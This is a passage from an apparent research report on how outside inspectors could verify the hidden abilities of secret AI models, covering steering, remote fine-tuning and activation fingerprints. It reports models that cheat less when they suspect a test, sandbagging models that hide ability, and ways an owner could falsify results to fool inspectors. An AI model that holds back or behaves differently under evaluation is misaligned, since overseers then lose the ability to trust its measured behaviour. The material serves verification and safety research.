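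Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar pattern. Its system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports "modest increases" in certain forms of behaviour after researchers suppressed the signs of awareness. In Opus 4.7, suppression increased deceptive behaviour more sharply than in earlier models, which Anthropic called moderately concerning. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5's internals can largely distinguish tests from real use, but with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

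Counting how often a model mentions the test misses cases in which it believes it is being tested but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found such cases in Opus 4.6 using a tool they built to translate activations into English. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewers found signs inside Claude Mythos 5.2 that this awareness had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit conversations, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema criticizes the system card for giving almost no estimate of how the model would have behaved without that awareness.

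The effect may be larger in the newest models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a chance to cheat, and it did in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment measured behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is a reason not to assume that the effect will stay as modest as it was in older models.

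Changing the prompt requires no access to activations and may work better than steering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a particular marker when it treats a scenario as a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, while steering with vectors reduced it less. An inspector should try prompting as well as steering, because a small effect from steering may only mean that the steering was weak.

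Models can also learn to detect steering. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to do this, and the best one detected 95.5% of edits with no false alarms on unedited runs. This didn't help the models resist steering, and they became easier to steer. But a model that detects an inspector's edits could also tell that it is being tested.

Steering gives weaker evidence about behaviour than about ability. Removing one direction is very unlikely to teach a model how to break into a network, so if the edited model does it, the knowledge was already there. But strong steering can easily make a model behave in ways it never would on its own, as the refusal to discuss yoga showed. If a steered model starts to deceive people, the inspector needs to know whether steering it equally hard in a random direction would have had the same effect.

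### Reading a success and a failure

If an agreement bans models that can break into a certain class of network, and the edited model does so repeatedly in a realistic test, then it has the banned ability. Any damage from the edit strengthens this conclusion, because the undamaged model is probably more capable. The result is a lower bound, and the model's best performance could be much higher.

A failure is much harder to read. The inspector can check some of the possible explanations:

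| Why the edited model failed | What the inspector can check |
|---|---|
| It lacks the ability | Nothing shows this directly |
| The edit damaged it | Does it still do harmless tasks of similar length? Does removing a random direction hurt as much? |
| The direction was a poor one | Does the model still refuse? Does adding the direction make it refuse harmless requests? |
| A classifier or hidden system prompt interfered | Do the refusals have identical wording? Will the owner disclose the full input? |
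| It held back without refusing | Does it do better when it doesn't suspect a test? |
| The owner never applied the edit | Does an edit with a known effect produce that effect? |

The check on the direction takes little effort, and researchers already use it. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of refusals on questions about hazardous knowledge, the team confirmed that adding and removing their direction both had the expected effect before they relied on it. If the direction fails this check, the inspector can look for a better one or try to remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

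An owner who reads each request can evade the last check in the table by applying the edit to the question about yoga and skipping it for the question about networks. To catch this, the inspector would have to verify the returned activations.

How much a failure should change the inspector's mind depends on how likely the edit was to reveal the ability if it was there. Call that probability $q$. If the inspector starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability, and a model without it always fails, then after a failure the chance is

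$$\frac{0.5\,(1-q)}{0.5\,(1-q) + 0.5} = \frac{1-q}{2-q}.$$

With $q = 0.9$, the chance falls to about 9%, which is fairly reassuring. With $q = 0.3$, which might be realistic for a poor direction or a badly damaged reasoning model, the chance is 41%. If the owner skipped the edit and the model refused as usual, $q$ is 0 and the chance is still 50%.

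## Gradients and fine-tuning on the owner's hardware

If a model still fails a task after an inspector removes its refusals, the inspector can try training it on that task. Fine-tuning on a few worked examples sometimes brings out abilities that editing activations doesn't. The inspector doesn't need a copy of the weights for this, and companies already sell remote training.

### Training a model through Tinker

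Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI company, launched a remote training service called Tinker in October 2025, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025). Thinking Machines' *Tinker* explains that users write a training program and run it on an ordinary computer without GPUs. They choose the data and the measure of error, and the company's servers do the heavy calculation.

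A round of training and testing takes five calls. This version condenses the example in Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*:

```
trainer = service.create_lora_training_client(base_model="Qwen/Qwen3-8B")
trainer.forward_backward(data, "cross_entropy")
trainer.optim_step(AdamParams(learning_rate=1e-4))
tuned = trainer.save_weights_and_get_sampling_client()
tuned.sample(prompt, 1, params)
```

The first call attaches a small trainable add-on, called an adapter, to a model on the server. `forward_backward` runs the model on the user's data, measures the loss and computes the gradients, and `optim_step` uses them to update the adapter. Users normally repeat these two calls many times. The last two calls save a snapshot of the tuned model and get an answer from it.

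Thinking Machines' pages differ on whether users receive the gradients. *TrainingClient* lists them among the results of `forward_backward`, but *tinker.types.ForwardBackwardOutput* shows no field for them, only outputs for each example and some overall metrics. The gradients probably stay on the server. Users do get the loss and the log-probability of each word they are training the model to produce.

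Tinker users can also save and export the tuned weights, as Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* describes. This is harmless because Tinker trains models whose weights are already public. These include Thinking Machines' own first model, Inkling, whose full weights are free to download, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Tinker therefore shows that remote training works, but its base models have never needed to be kept secret.

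The owner of a secret model could offer the same calls without the export, and wouldn't have to send the model to Thinking Machines. TuFT's *Chat Supervised Fine-Tuning (SFT)* describes a server that accepts Tinker's calls and runs on local GPUs. TuFT's developers ran their example on two GPUs.

### One step with a low-rank adapter

Suppose an inspector wants to teach the model an invented fact: "The code for locker 12 is 40718265." The training example consists of the text and a weight for each token, as Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* explains. Tokens in the first part of the sentence get a weight of 0 and the digits get a weight of 1, so the loss counts only the digits:

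$$L = -\sum_i w_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token at position $i$. If each digit is one token and the model gives all ten digits equal probability, every $p_i$ is 0.1 and the loss is $8 \times \ln 10 \approx 18.4$. Once the model has learned the code, the loss is close to zero.

Full fine-tuning would change every weight in the model. Tinker instead uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original matrix $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* gives the formula:

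$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. At Tinker's default rank of 32, $B$ is 4,096 by 32 and $A$ is 32 by 4,096, so together they have 262,144 entries, 1.6% as many as $W$. Adapters for all the matrices in all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B have about 84 million entries and take up 168 megabytes.

With the adapter in place, an input $x$ produces the output $y = Wx + BAx$. Let $g$ be the list of slopes of the loss with respect to $y$. The chain rule then gives the slopes for the two thin matrices:

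$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = g\,(Ax)^\top \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = B^\top g\, x^\top$$

Training usually starts with $B$ set to zero, so at first the adapter has no effect. Take vectors of two numbers and a rank of 1, with $x = (1, 2)$ and $A = (0.5, 0.5)$, so that $Ax = 1.5$. Suppose $g = (-0.4, 0.2)$, which means that the loss would fall if the first output rose and the second fell. The slopes for $B$ are $1.5 \times (-0.4, 0.2) = (-0.6, 0.3)$. A step of 0.1 times the slopes, in the direction that lowers the loss, gives

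$$B = (0.06, -0.03).$$

For the same $x$, the output now changes by $1.5 \times B = (0.09, -0.045)$, and the loss falls by about $0.4 \times 0.09 + 0.2 \times 0.045 = 0.045$. $W$ is exactly as it was, and so is $A$, because its slopes are zero while $B$ is zero. (Tinker's optimizer, Adam, also rescales each step according to the size of recent slopes.)

Thinking Machines reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small datasets and in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from grades on its own attempts, but falls behind on large datasets. As a very rough rule, the adapter should have at least as many parameters as there are tokens to learn. By that rule, an adapter with 84 million parameters is large enough for an inspector with a few hundred worked examples, which contain far fewer than 84 million tokens.

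### What gradients add and what they give away

Tinker computes gradients for the adapter's weights, but gradients with respect to activations and inputs are often more useful for studying a model. NNsight can compute these on open models.

One use is to find out which activations caused an answer. The activation patching map described earlier needed 640 separate swaps, one for each layer and position. If $s$ is the score of the answer, $h$ an activation and $h'$ its replacement, the gradient estimates the effect of a swap without running it:

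$$\Delta s \approx (h' - h) \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial h}$$

One run on each prompt and one backward pass give estimates for all 640 swaps. The estimates assume that the score changes linearly, which can be badly wrong for a large change, so the inspector should actually run the most promising swaps.

Gradients also speed up the search for an input that triggers a behaviour. If $e_a$ is the starting vector for token $a$, swapping in token $b$ changes the loss by about $(e_b - e_a) \cdot \partial L / \partial e_a$. A single backward pass therefore ranks all 128,000 substitutes at every position of the prompt. Testing every one-token change to a 20-token prompt would take about 2.6 million runs of the model. But the inspector has to specify the behaviour first, because the loss measures how close the model is to producing it.

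Charnock and colleagues warn that access to gradients could help an evaluator recover a model's internal parameters, or even its weights. The model's final step shows how. For a correct token $y$, the slope of the loss with respect to the vector that $W_U$ multiplies is

$$\sum_j p_j w_j - w_y,$$

where $w_j$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $j$. Suppose an inspector sends the same prompt twice, once with "Paris" as the correct answer and once with "Rome". The sum is the same both times, so subtracting one gradient from the other leaves $w_{\text{Paris}} - w_{\text{Rome}}$. Repeating this for every token gives the whole matrix, except for one unknown vector added to every row. That vector doesn't matter, because it raises all the scores equally and softmax ignores it. The 128,000 gradients take up about a gigabyte, the same as the matrix.

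Weight gradients also reveal activations. For a single token, $\partial L / \partial W = g x^\top$, where $x$ is the layer's input and $g$ is the gradient at its output, so each row is a multiple of $x$. A downloaded LoRA adapter can leak in a similar way, because its matrix $B$ starts at zero and is a multiple of its gradient after one step of plain gradient descent. Adam obscures this because its first step keeps little more than the sign of each gradient entry. Still, an owner who refuses to return gradients has reason to be cautious about letting inspectors download adapters.

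| What the owner returns | What the inspector can do with it | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Trace the causes of an answer, search quickly for triggers | Activations and, after enough requests, whole matrices |
| The loss only | See whether training is working, search slowly by trial | One number per request |
| The tuned model's answers only | Measure what the model can do after training | What an ordinary user of the tuned model would see, including any dangerous help |

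An inspector who fine-tunes a model to measure its ability mainly needs the model's answers. The loss is also useful, because poor answers reveal little about ability if the loss never fell. The server can compute and apply the gradients without showing them to the inspector, so the owner has good reason to return the answers and losses but withhold the gradients. An inspector who wants to trace causes inside the model has a stronger case for seeing gradients. The owner could limit that access to gradients for a few activations, or return only the estimates computed from them.

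Tinker also lets inspectors hide their loss function from the model's owner, though the owner still sees every text in the training data. According to Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions*, users can write their own formula for the model's error, or loss, and run it on their own machine. The server sends the log-probabilities, and the user's computer works out how the loss changes with each one and sends back only those slopes. The server uses them to compute the same gradients it would have computed from the loss function itself. This takes 1.5 times as much calculation and up to three times as long.

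### Bringing out a hidden skill

To test whether training reveals hidden abilities, researchers need models known to have them. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models by training them to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to answer like a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

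On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, training on a single correct answer was often enough to recover most of the model's password-locked ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because one letter contains far less information than a full solution. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked other kinds, even when they had a different password.

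The quality of the examples mattered. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, the locked models improved beyond that model but never reached their own full ability, even with more examples of the same quality. An inspector might have no good examples if the model is better at the task than any available expert. Reinforcement learning can help because it only requires someone to recognise a good answer. In these tests, it recovered most of the ability, provided the model's first attempts were good enough to build on.

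Most of these models had about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers had hidden the abilities in a simple way. In the UK AI Security Institute's later game, the side hiding abilities had more freedom to use clever methods.

### The auditing game

In the sandbagging game mentioned earlier, Taylor and colleagues gave a team five models, two of which, Cedar and Oak, performed below their ability on some tests. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three were harmless, though two behaved oddly, such as by overusing double negatives or switching languages.

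In 160 person-hours without training access, the team judged one of the five models correctly. It was suspicious of all three harmless models and wrote that Cedar was the only one of the five fit for release. The team put the chance that one of the harmless models was hiding ability at 95%, although that model was a padded copy of the one the team was using as its trusted comparison.

The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train. It fine-tuned models on one correct solution to a task and looked for a jump in the score. Some methods in the table come from follow-up work after the game, when everyone knew the answers:

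| Method | On the models hiding ability | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts, trying different prompts | Missed Cedar, raised some suspicion of Oak | All three harmless models looked suspicious |
| Deception probes | Flagged Cedar, failed on Oak | Double negatives set them off |
| Random noise in the weights | Best scores rose by 9% on average | Also rose by 4% where the models weren't holding back |
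| Training on one correct solution | Restored full performance in both | Some harmless models gained about 10 points, and far more on one game |
| Training not to refuse | No improvement, and most scores fell | – |

Training worked best, but the team still judged only two of the five correctly. Its confidence that Cedar was hiding ability rose from 25% to 96%. Its judgment of Oak went from right to wrong because the team ran out of time to train on the hacking challenges, and training on other subjects had no effect there. Follow-up work showed that one correct hacking solution would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

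So an inspector worried about hacking has to train the model on hacking, because training on a harmless substitute might reveal nothing. Anti-refusal training failed, and the previous section's method of removing refusals might not have exposed these two models either, because a model can stop refusing and still hold back. Taylor and colleagues didn't test steering, but they suggest it as a next step.

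The probes did a little better than the final score implies. They gave clearly raised readings for Cedar on many tests, but the team didn't trust the readings enough to act on them. The remote inspector has the same difficulty, because a jump in a test score is easy to understand, but a probe's warning is hard to confirm without already knowing the answer.

Only two models in the game hid ability, and both were built from Llama 3.3 70B, so the results can't show how often training would succeed. Taylor and colleagues note that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hold back for reasons of their own. A model might perform well only when it seems to be in training. Training a reasoning model on another model's solutions could also disrupt its own way of reasoning. Reinforcement learning avoids that problem, but it fails if the model never makes a good attempt for the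 grader to reward.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained the model heavily to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it, because anyone would be able to fine-tune the released model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model to solve hacking challenges in a coding environment.

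The tuned models did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the "High" danger level in the company's safety framework. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the larger gpt-oss model did not reach High in either field, even with the company's best training tools.

A failure after this much training is stronger evidence of a limit than a failure after one example. But OpenAI designed the training, ran it and judged the result, and it wanted to release the model. Since the weights are public, others can at least repeat the work. If the weights were secret, an outside inspector would need remote training access, a lot of the owner's computing time, and training tasks about as good as the owner's.

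### Revealing a skill or teaching it

One objection is that fine-tuning might have taught the model the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that with an ordinary model, it isn't always clear whether fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability or teaches it again. They face a similar question with prompts. Asking a model to act as a professional translator is a fair way to test its French, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt supplies part of the skill.

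Some gains in the auditing game clearly came from teaching. Nearly every model became almost perfect at noughts and crosses after one example, because the opponent always played the same way and the model could repeat the winning moves. Oak's result is less clear, because training raised its hacking score by 35 points, while the password, which unlocked its hidden ability, raised it by only 13. The other 22 points could be new ability, or ability that the original model also failed to show by default.

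A small data budget is one reply. A single worked solution is too short to contain the skill of solving hundreds of different problems, so a model that suddenly solves them must have had most of what it needed. Reinforcement learning can also supply little information. A pass or fail is at most one bit, so 1,000 graded attempts tell the model at most 125 bytes about which answers are right. (This doesn't cover facts the model picks up along the way, for instance from web pages, as gpt-oss could in its biology training.)

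An inspector could run the test with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples and plot the scores. A big jump after one example suggests that the ability was already there, while a slow climb looks more like learning. But a slow climb doesn't rule out an existing ability, because the models in the multiple-choice tests needed hundreds of examples to show knowledge they certainly had.

The other reply is to give the same training to a comparison model that lacks the skill. If the suspect model rises from 40% to 75% and the comparison model from 40% to 50%, the training could have taught about 10 points of the suspect model's gain, leaving 25 points unexplained. The comparison only works if the two models learn at similar speeds. The game's trusted model had 8 billion parameters and Cedar had 70 billion, and a larger model may learn more from each example. An early checkpoint of the suspect model would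 be a closer match, but the owner would have to provide it.

Sometimes it doesn't matter whether fine-tuning taught a model a skill or revealed one it already had. OpenAI wanted to know what an attacker could turn gpt-oss into, and a taught skill is as dangerous as a revealed one. An agreement between states could likewise limit the ability a model may reach after training on a fixed number of examples with a fixed amount of computing. The distinction matters much more if the inspector wants to accuse the owner of hiding an ability, since fine-tuning can also improve a model that was hiding nothing. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers concentrate for now on removing possible underperformance through training, which they found easier than proving that it was there.

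### Checking that the training took place

A training job can fail because of an honest mistake. LoRA needs a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, and Thinking Machines warns that people often keep the full fine-tuning rate and wrongly conclude that LoRA works badly. A dishonest owner could also skip the training and return answers from the original model. In both cases the inspector would see no improvement and might conclude that the model lacks the ability.

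An inspector can use an invented locker code to test whether the training data reached the owner's system. The inspector chooses eight digits at random, checks that the model doesn't know them, and mixes a few sentences containing them into the real training data. Afterwards, the inspector asks for the code in a fresh conversation. A model that hasn't seen the code has a one in 100 million chance of guessing it, so a correct answer is very good evidence that the code reached whatever system is answering.

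If the model can repeat a code that the inspector put in the training data, then normally some model was trained. But the owner has read the data and could slip the code into a hidden prompt. To make this harder, the inspector can teach a rule instead of a fact, such as an invented way of encoding words, and test it on words that weren't in the data. Some model would then have to learn the rule, either by training or from examples in its prompt, so the owner would save less effort by faking the fine-tuning.

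An owner could also train on the locker code and leave out the hacking examples. The inspector can guard against this by building the check into those examples, for instance by having every solution save its results under an odd file name. If the tuned model names files the same way on new problems, it probably learned from the solutions. The file name should not affect whether a solution works, or it would affect the score.

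None of these checks shows which model the owner trained. Suppose the owner declares a strong model but trains a weaker one with no hacking ability. The weaker model can memorise eight digits, so it passes the check but fails the hacking test, and the inspector wrongly clears the declared model. A high score on the hacking test would be stronger evidence, since the owner must have at least one model that can do the task.

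A third party with a reference copy of the declared model could check that the training used that model by repeating it. The adapter starts from random numbers, but users can fix them with a seed, according to Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.LoraConfig*. With the same seed, data and settings, the reference copy should produce nearly the same loss at each step. Small rounding differences between machines can grow as training continues, so the first few steps are the best ones to compare. A different model would almost certainly give different losses from the first step. Without a reference copy, the inspector would need other evidence that the losses came from the declared weights, such as a cryptographic proof of the computation.

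## Detecting false activations with fingerprints

An owner can falsify the results of a remote experiment by running a weaker model than the one it declared, or by running the declared model on a different input, as in Goyal and colleagues' experiment with swapped answers. It can also change the vectors before sending them, or skip the inspector's edit and return the ordinary output.

People who rent open models from small computing companies have a milder version of this problem. A customer may pay for a 70-billion-parameter model and get answers from a 7-billion-parameter one, which is cheaper to run. Several groups have built checks for this. The company usually returns an activation fingerprint, a short summary of the model's hidden states, and the customer recomputes it with a trusted copy of the model.

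### TOPLOC and the 128 largest values

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) makes a fingerprint from the largest activations in the last hidden layer. Small activations are less reliable because two nearly equal values can cancel to exactly zero on one machine and leave a tiny remainder on another.

For every 32 new tokens, the company picks out the 128 largest values and notes their positions. Storing each position takes 4 bytes and each value takes 2, so a plain list would need 768 bytes. TOPLOC stores a polynomial instead. Just as one straight line passes through any two points, one polynomial with 128 coefficients passes through 128 points:

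$$P(x_i) = v_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 128$$

Here $x_i$ is a position and $v_i$ is the value there. The arithmetic uses whole numbers and keeps only remainders after division by a chosen number $m$, which avoids rounding. The coefficients take 256 bytes and $m$ takes 2, for a total of 258, while the full vectors for 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B would take about 262,000.

The checker runs the prompt and the answer through the reference copy and finds the 128 largest values. It then evaluates the polynomial at their positions and compares the results with those values. The fingerprint doesn't have to include the positions, because the largest values are in nearly the same positions in both copies when the activations are genuine.

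The models in these tests mostly used a 16-bit format that stores numbers in a form like scientific notation, with an exponent for the rough size and a mantissa for the digits. TOPLOC rejects a fingerprint if more than 90 of the 128 exponents differ. Where the exponents match, it also rejects the fingerprint if the average gap between mantissas is above 10 or the median gap is above 8. In honest runs on different GPUs and software, at least 100 exponents matched, the average gap never exceeded 6.3 and the median never exceeded 4.

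Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC was 100% accurate. It detected every swap among four models and every hidden instruction, including one to always praise tacos. It also detected when companies used 16-bit arithmetic after promising 32-bit, and it never rejected an honest run.

### SVIP's secret test

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SVIP*, designed a check that doesn't require the customer to run the large model at all. A platform that connects customers with computing companies prepares it in advance:

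1. The platform runs the genuine model on many prompts and collects its last-layer hidden states.
2. It trains one small network to compress these states into a vector $z$ of about 4 kilobytes, and another, $f$, to predict a label from $z$.
3. The correct label, $y(x, s)$, depends on the prompt $x$ and a secret $s$ of 48 bits. The customer receives the secret, and the computing company receives only a scrambled form of it to feed into the compression.

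When the company answers a prompt, it also returns $z$. The customer computes the correct label and accepts the answer if the prediction is close enough:

$$\lVert f(z) - y(x, s) \rVert < \eta$$

Sun and colleagues set the threshold $\eta$ so that about 95% of honest runs pass. In their tests, SVIP rejected under 5% of honest answers and accepted under 3% of false ones. They calculate that combining 30 prompts would reduce both error rates to less than one in 100,000.

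The secret is essential because without it, a company could compute the label itself and search for any vector that produces it, instead of running a language model. This attack worked 99.9% of the time on a version with no secret. Even with a secret $s$, a company that collects several hundred prompts under the same $s$ can train a small model to imitate the right vectors, so the platform has to change $s$ regularly.

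SVIP has two weaknesses that matter more to an inspector than to a customer. First, the false answers in these tests came from models with at most 7 billion parameters, standing in for models with 13 to 70 billion. A fine-tuned copy of the declared model, like model B in the earlier example, would have hidden states much more similar to the declared model's. Second, the vector $z$ comes from the prompt and not from the answer, so an owner could run the declared model on the prompt, return a genuine $z$ and let another model write the answer. Running both models would make no sense for a company trying to save money, but a government hiding a dangerous ability could easily afford it.

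### Activation-DiFR's random projections

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, compress each hidden state with random directions. The company and the checker use a shared random seed to generate the same matrix $P$, which has $k$ rows of length 1 at right angles to one another. The company multiplies its activation $a$ by $P$ and sends the result. The checker does the same with the activation $\hat{a}$ from the reference copy and measures the distance between them:

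$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat{a} \rVert$$

With $k = 8$, the company sends 8 numbers per token instead of 4,096. The projection shrinks distances, but by a predictable amount on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert P(a - \hat{a}) \rVert^2 = \frac{k}{4096}\,\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2$$

Distances shrink to roughly 4% of their original size when $k = 8$. Rounding noise and the difference between two models shrink by about the same factor, so the checker can still tell the models apart.

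Karvonen and colleagues tested this on quantization, or storing a model's weights less precisely to save memory. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, two output tokens were enough to distinguish 4-bit weights from the proper 16-bit ones with an AUROC of 0.9997. Counting only thresholds at which fewer than 1% of honest runs were falsely flagged, the score was 0.985 with two tokens and 1.0 with four. A subtler change, storing the model's attention memory in 8 bits, took about 16 tokens to detect. Activation-DiFR needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

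An inspector who uses this fingerprint to check the owner's vectors should withhold the seed until the owner has returned them. An owner who knew the 8 directions in advance could alter a vector in the other 4,088 without changing the fingerprint.

### Does TOPLOC miss quantization?

TOPLOC's 100% score in Ong and colleagues' tests covers swapped models, altered prompts and the difference between 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. They didn't test 4-bit weights, and they say the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit runs is small. The score therefore doesn't contradict Karvonen and colleagues, who write that TOPLOC's single threshold fails to detect small changes such as quantization.

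TOPLOC's weakness is its fixed threshold, not its fingerprint. When Karvonen and colleagues instead trained a classifier on TOPLOC's measurements, it detected 4-bit weights from just a few tokens. The fixed threshold has to work for every model and type of hardware, so it is loose enough for a mildly altered model to pass. The 100% accuracy that Ong and colleagues reported therefore applies only to the changes they tested.

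An inspector would care most about a fine-tuned copy, but neither group's main tests included one that had lost only one ability. Such a copy might differ from the original only on questions about hacking, so the inspector should recheck the answers to those specific questions.

The inspector also needs a fingerprint of every layer the experiment uses. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes attacks designed to change a model's answer while leaving only a small trace in the last layer, which is the layer TOPLOC fingerprints. An owner could deceive a remote inspector with a simpler attack. If the probe reads layer 16, the owner could run the declared model, send a correct last-layer fingerprint and then alter the layer 16 vectors.

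### Why honest runs differ

Fingerprints need tolerances because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 has no effect either. If the machine adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

A GPU splits every long sum into pieces, in a way that depends on the type of GPU, the software version and the number of requests it is processing together. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives a calculation that comes to 0 on one Nvidia GPU, the L40S, and 0.0020 on another, the A100. Tiny differences like this can change which token the model chooses, and the rest of the answer then changes too. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers to one prompt in 1,000 runs, even though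 it always chose the top-scoring token.

To set a threshold, the checker runs the declared model honestly on the range of hardware and software the owner might use. It scores each run against the reference copy, then picks a value that few honest runs exceed. For example, *VeriLLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on an Apple chip and an Nvidia GPU, and found that 9 of 256 values had different exponents. When one machine ran a 4-bit version, the number rose to 42. A limit of 5%, or about 13 values, separates the two cases.

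Which runs count as honest is partly a matter of choice. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, switching to one widely used software library from the others changed the results about as much as using 8-bit attention memory did. They left that library out of their main pool of honest runs. An owner who wanted a looser threshold could insist on unusual hardware or software, and the inspector might struggle to show that this was unreasonable.

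*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that checkers mostly don't need tolerances. It is written with agreements between rival states in mind. Repeated runs matched bit for bit when the GPU type, software, number format, division of the model across GPUs and batch size (the number of requests processed together) stayed the same. This held even on different physical cards rented from different companies, and the content of the other requests in the batch made no difference. The exception was some software for compressed models, in which parallel parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish.

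Most of these conditions stay fixed while a model is in use, so the owner would only have to log the batch size, one whole number for each run. The checker doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor, and used it to predict every bit of a full run of a 4-billion-parameter model. Because the prediction is exact, the owner can't blame a discrepancy on rounding. The checker could also detect an extra request hidden in the batch, because adding one often changes the last few bits of the other requests' results. This wouldn't always work, because some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results.

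Owners could also change how they run the model. Cankaya reports that software from Thinking Machines gives the same result at any batch size but processes about 20% fewer tokens per second. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) proposes using whole numbers, which have the same sum in any order. The checker can then compare a single hash of the output, but the owner has to run an approximation of the original model.

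### Token-DiFR's shared random seed

A fingerprint can match perfectly even if the declared model would never have generated the answer. Suppose B, the copy without the hacking knowledge, generates "I don't know how to attack that server." The owner then runs A, the declared model, on this sentence and records its hidden states. The reference copy computes the same states from the same sentence, so the fingerprint passes.

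Karvonen and colleagues describe such a fingerprint as proof of "reconstructability". It shows that a forward pass of the model over this text produces these activations, but not that the model generated the text. Ong and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in TOPLOC, which can't detect when a cheaper model drafted the text.

Token-DiFR, the other method in Karvonen and colleagues' paper, checks the choice of words. Models normally pick tokens with some randomness. One common way is to add random noise to each token's score and take the highest total:

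$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $g_i$ is the noise, and $T$ is the temperature, which sets how much the noise counts. If both sides use the same seed, they get the same noise. Take the prompt "My favourite city is", with $T = 1$ and only three possible tokens:

| Token | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2.0 | −0.3 | 1.7 |
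| Lyon | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Rome | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The model has to choose "Lyon". If the owner reports "Paris" instead, the checker records a gap of 2.2 − 1.7 = 0.5. For "Rome", the gap is 1.6. Rounding differences can reverse a near tie, so the checker averages the gaps over many tokens. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens, using only the text of the answers.

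The inspector should choose the seed. Otherwise, the owner could try thousands of seeds until A happened to write a refusal. Sampling at temperature zero has no noise and needs no seed, but an owner could then run the right model only for requests at temperature zero.

Karvonen and colleagues tried the temperature-zero version on five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B to the public. The answers from two companies were consistent with the number formats they advertised, and the other three diverged more. Two of those three used an older conversation template, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score shows that a company's set-up differs from the reference, but it doesn't identify the cause.

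### How many answers to recheck

The checker can recheck a random sample of the answers. If a fraction $f$ of them are false and the checker rechecks $k$, the chance of picking at least one false answer is

$$1 - (1 - f)^k.$$

If 1% of answers are false and 300 are rechecked, the chance of catching the owner is $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$, assuming the checker recognises every false answer it rechecks. If it recognises only half of them, the chance falls to $1 - 0.995^{300} \approx 78\%$.

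False alarms make falsification harder to detect. If the threshold wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, the checker would expect about 3 alarms in 300 answers from an honest owner and about 6 from an owner who falsified 1% of them, a difference that could easily be chance. Exact matching has a large advantage here because the checker can demand an explanation after a single mismatch.

Random checks are also poor at catching rare lies. If the owner falsified only one answer in 10,000, rechecking 300 at random would find it about 3% of the time. An owner hiding a model's hacking ability might need to falsify only a few answers, so the inspector should recheck every answer that the conclusion depends on and use random checks for the rest.

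Rechecking the answers takes fewer computing resources than producing them, because the reference copy can read a whole text at once instead of writing it token by token. Karvonen and colleagues say this is often 3 to 5 times faster, Ong and colleagues say up to 100 times, and Wang and colleagues estimate that a check uses about 1% of the resources of the original run.

### The missing reference copy

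A checker with a reference copy can look for all four kinds of falsification. It runs the declared model on the declared input and compares every layer the experiment used. If the inspector asked for an edit, the checker makes the same edit on the copy, so the owner's vectors won't match if the owner skipped it.

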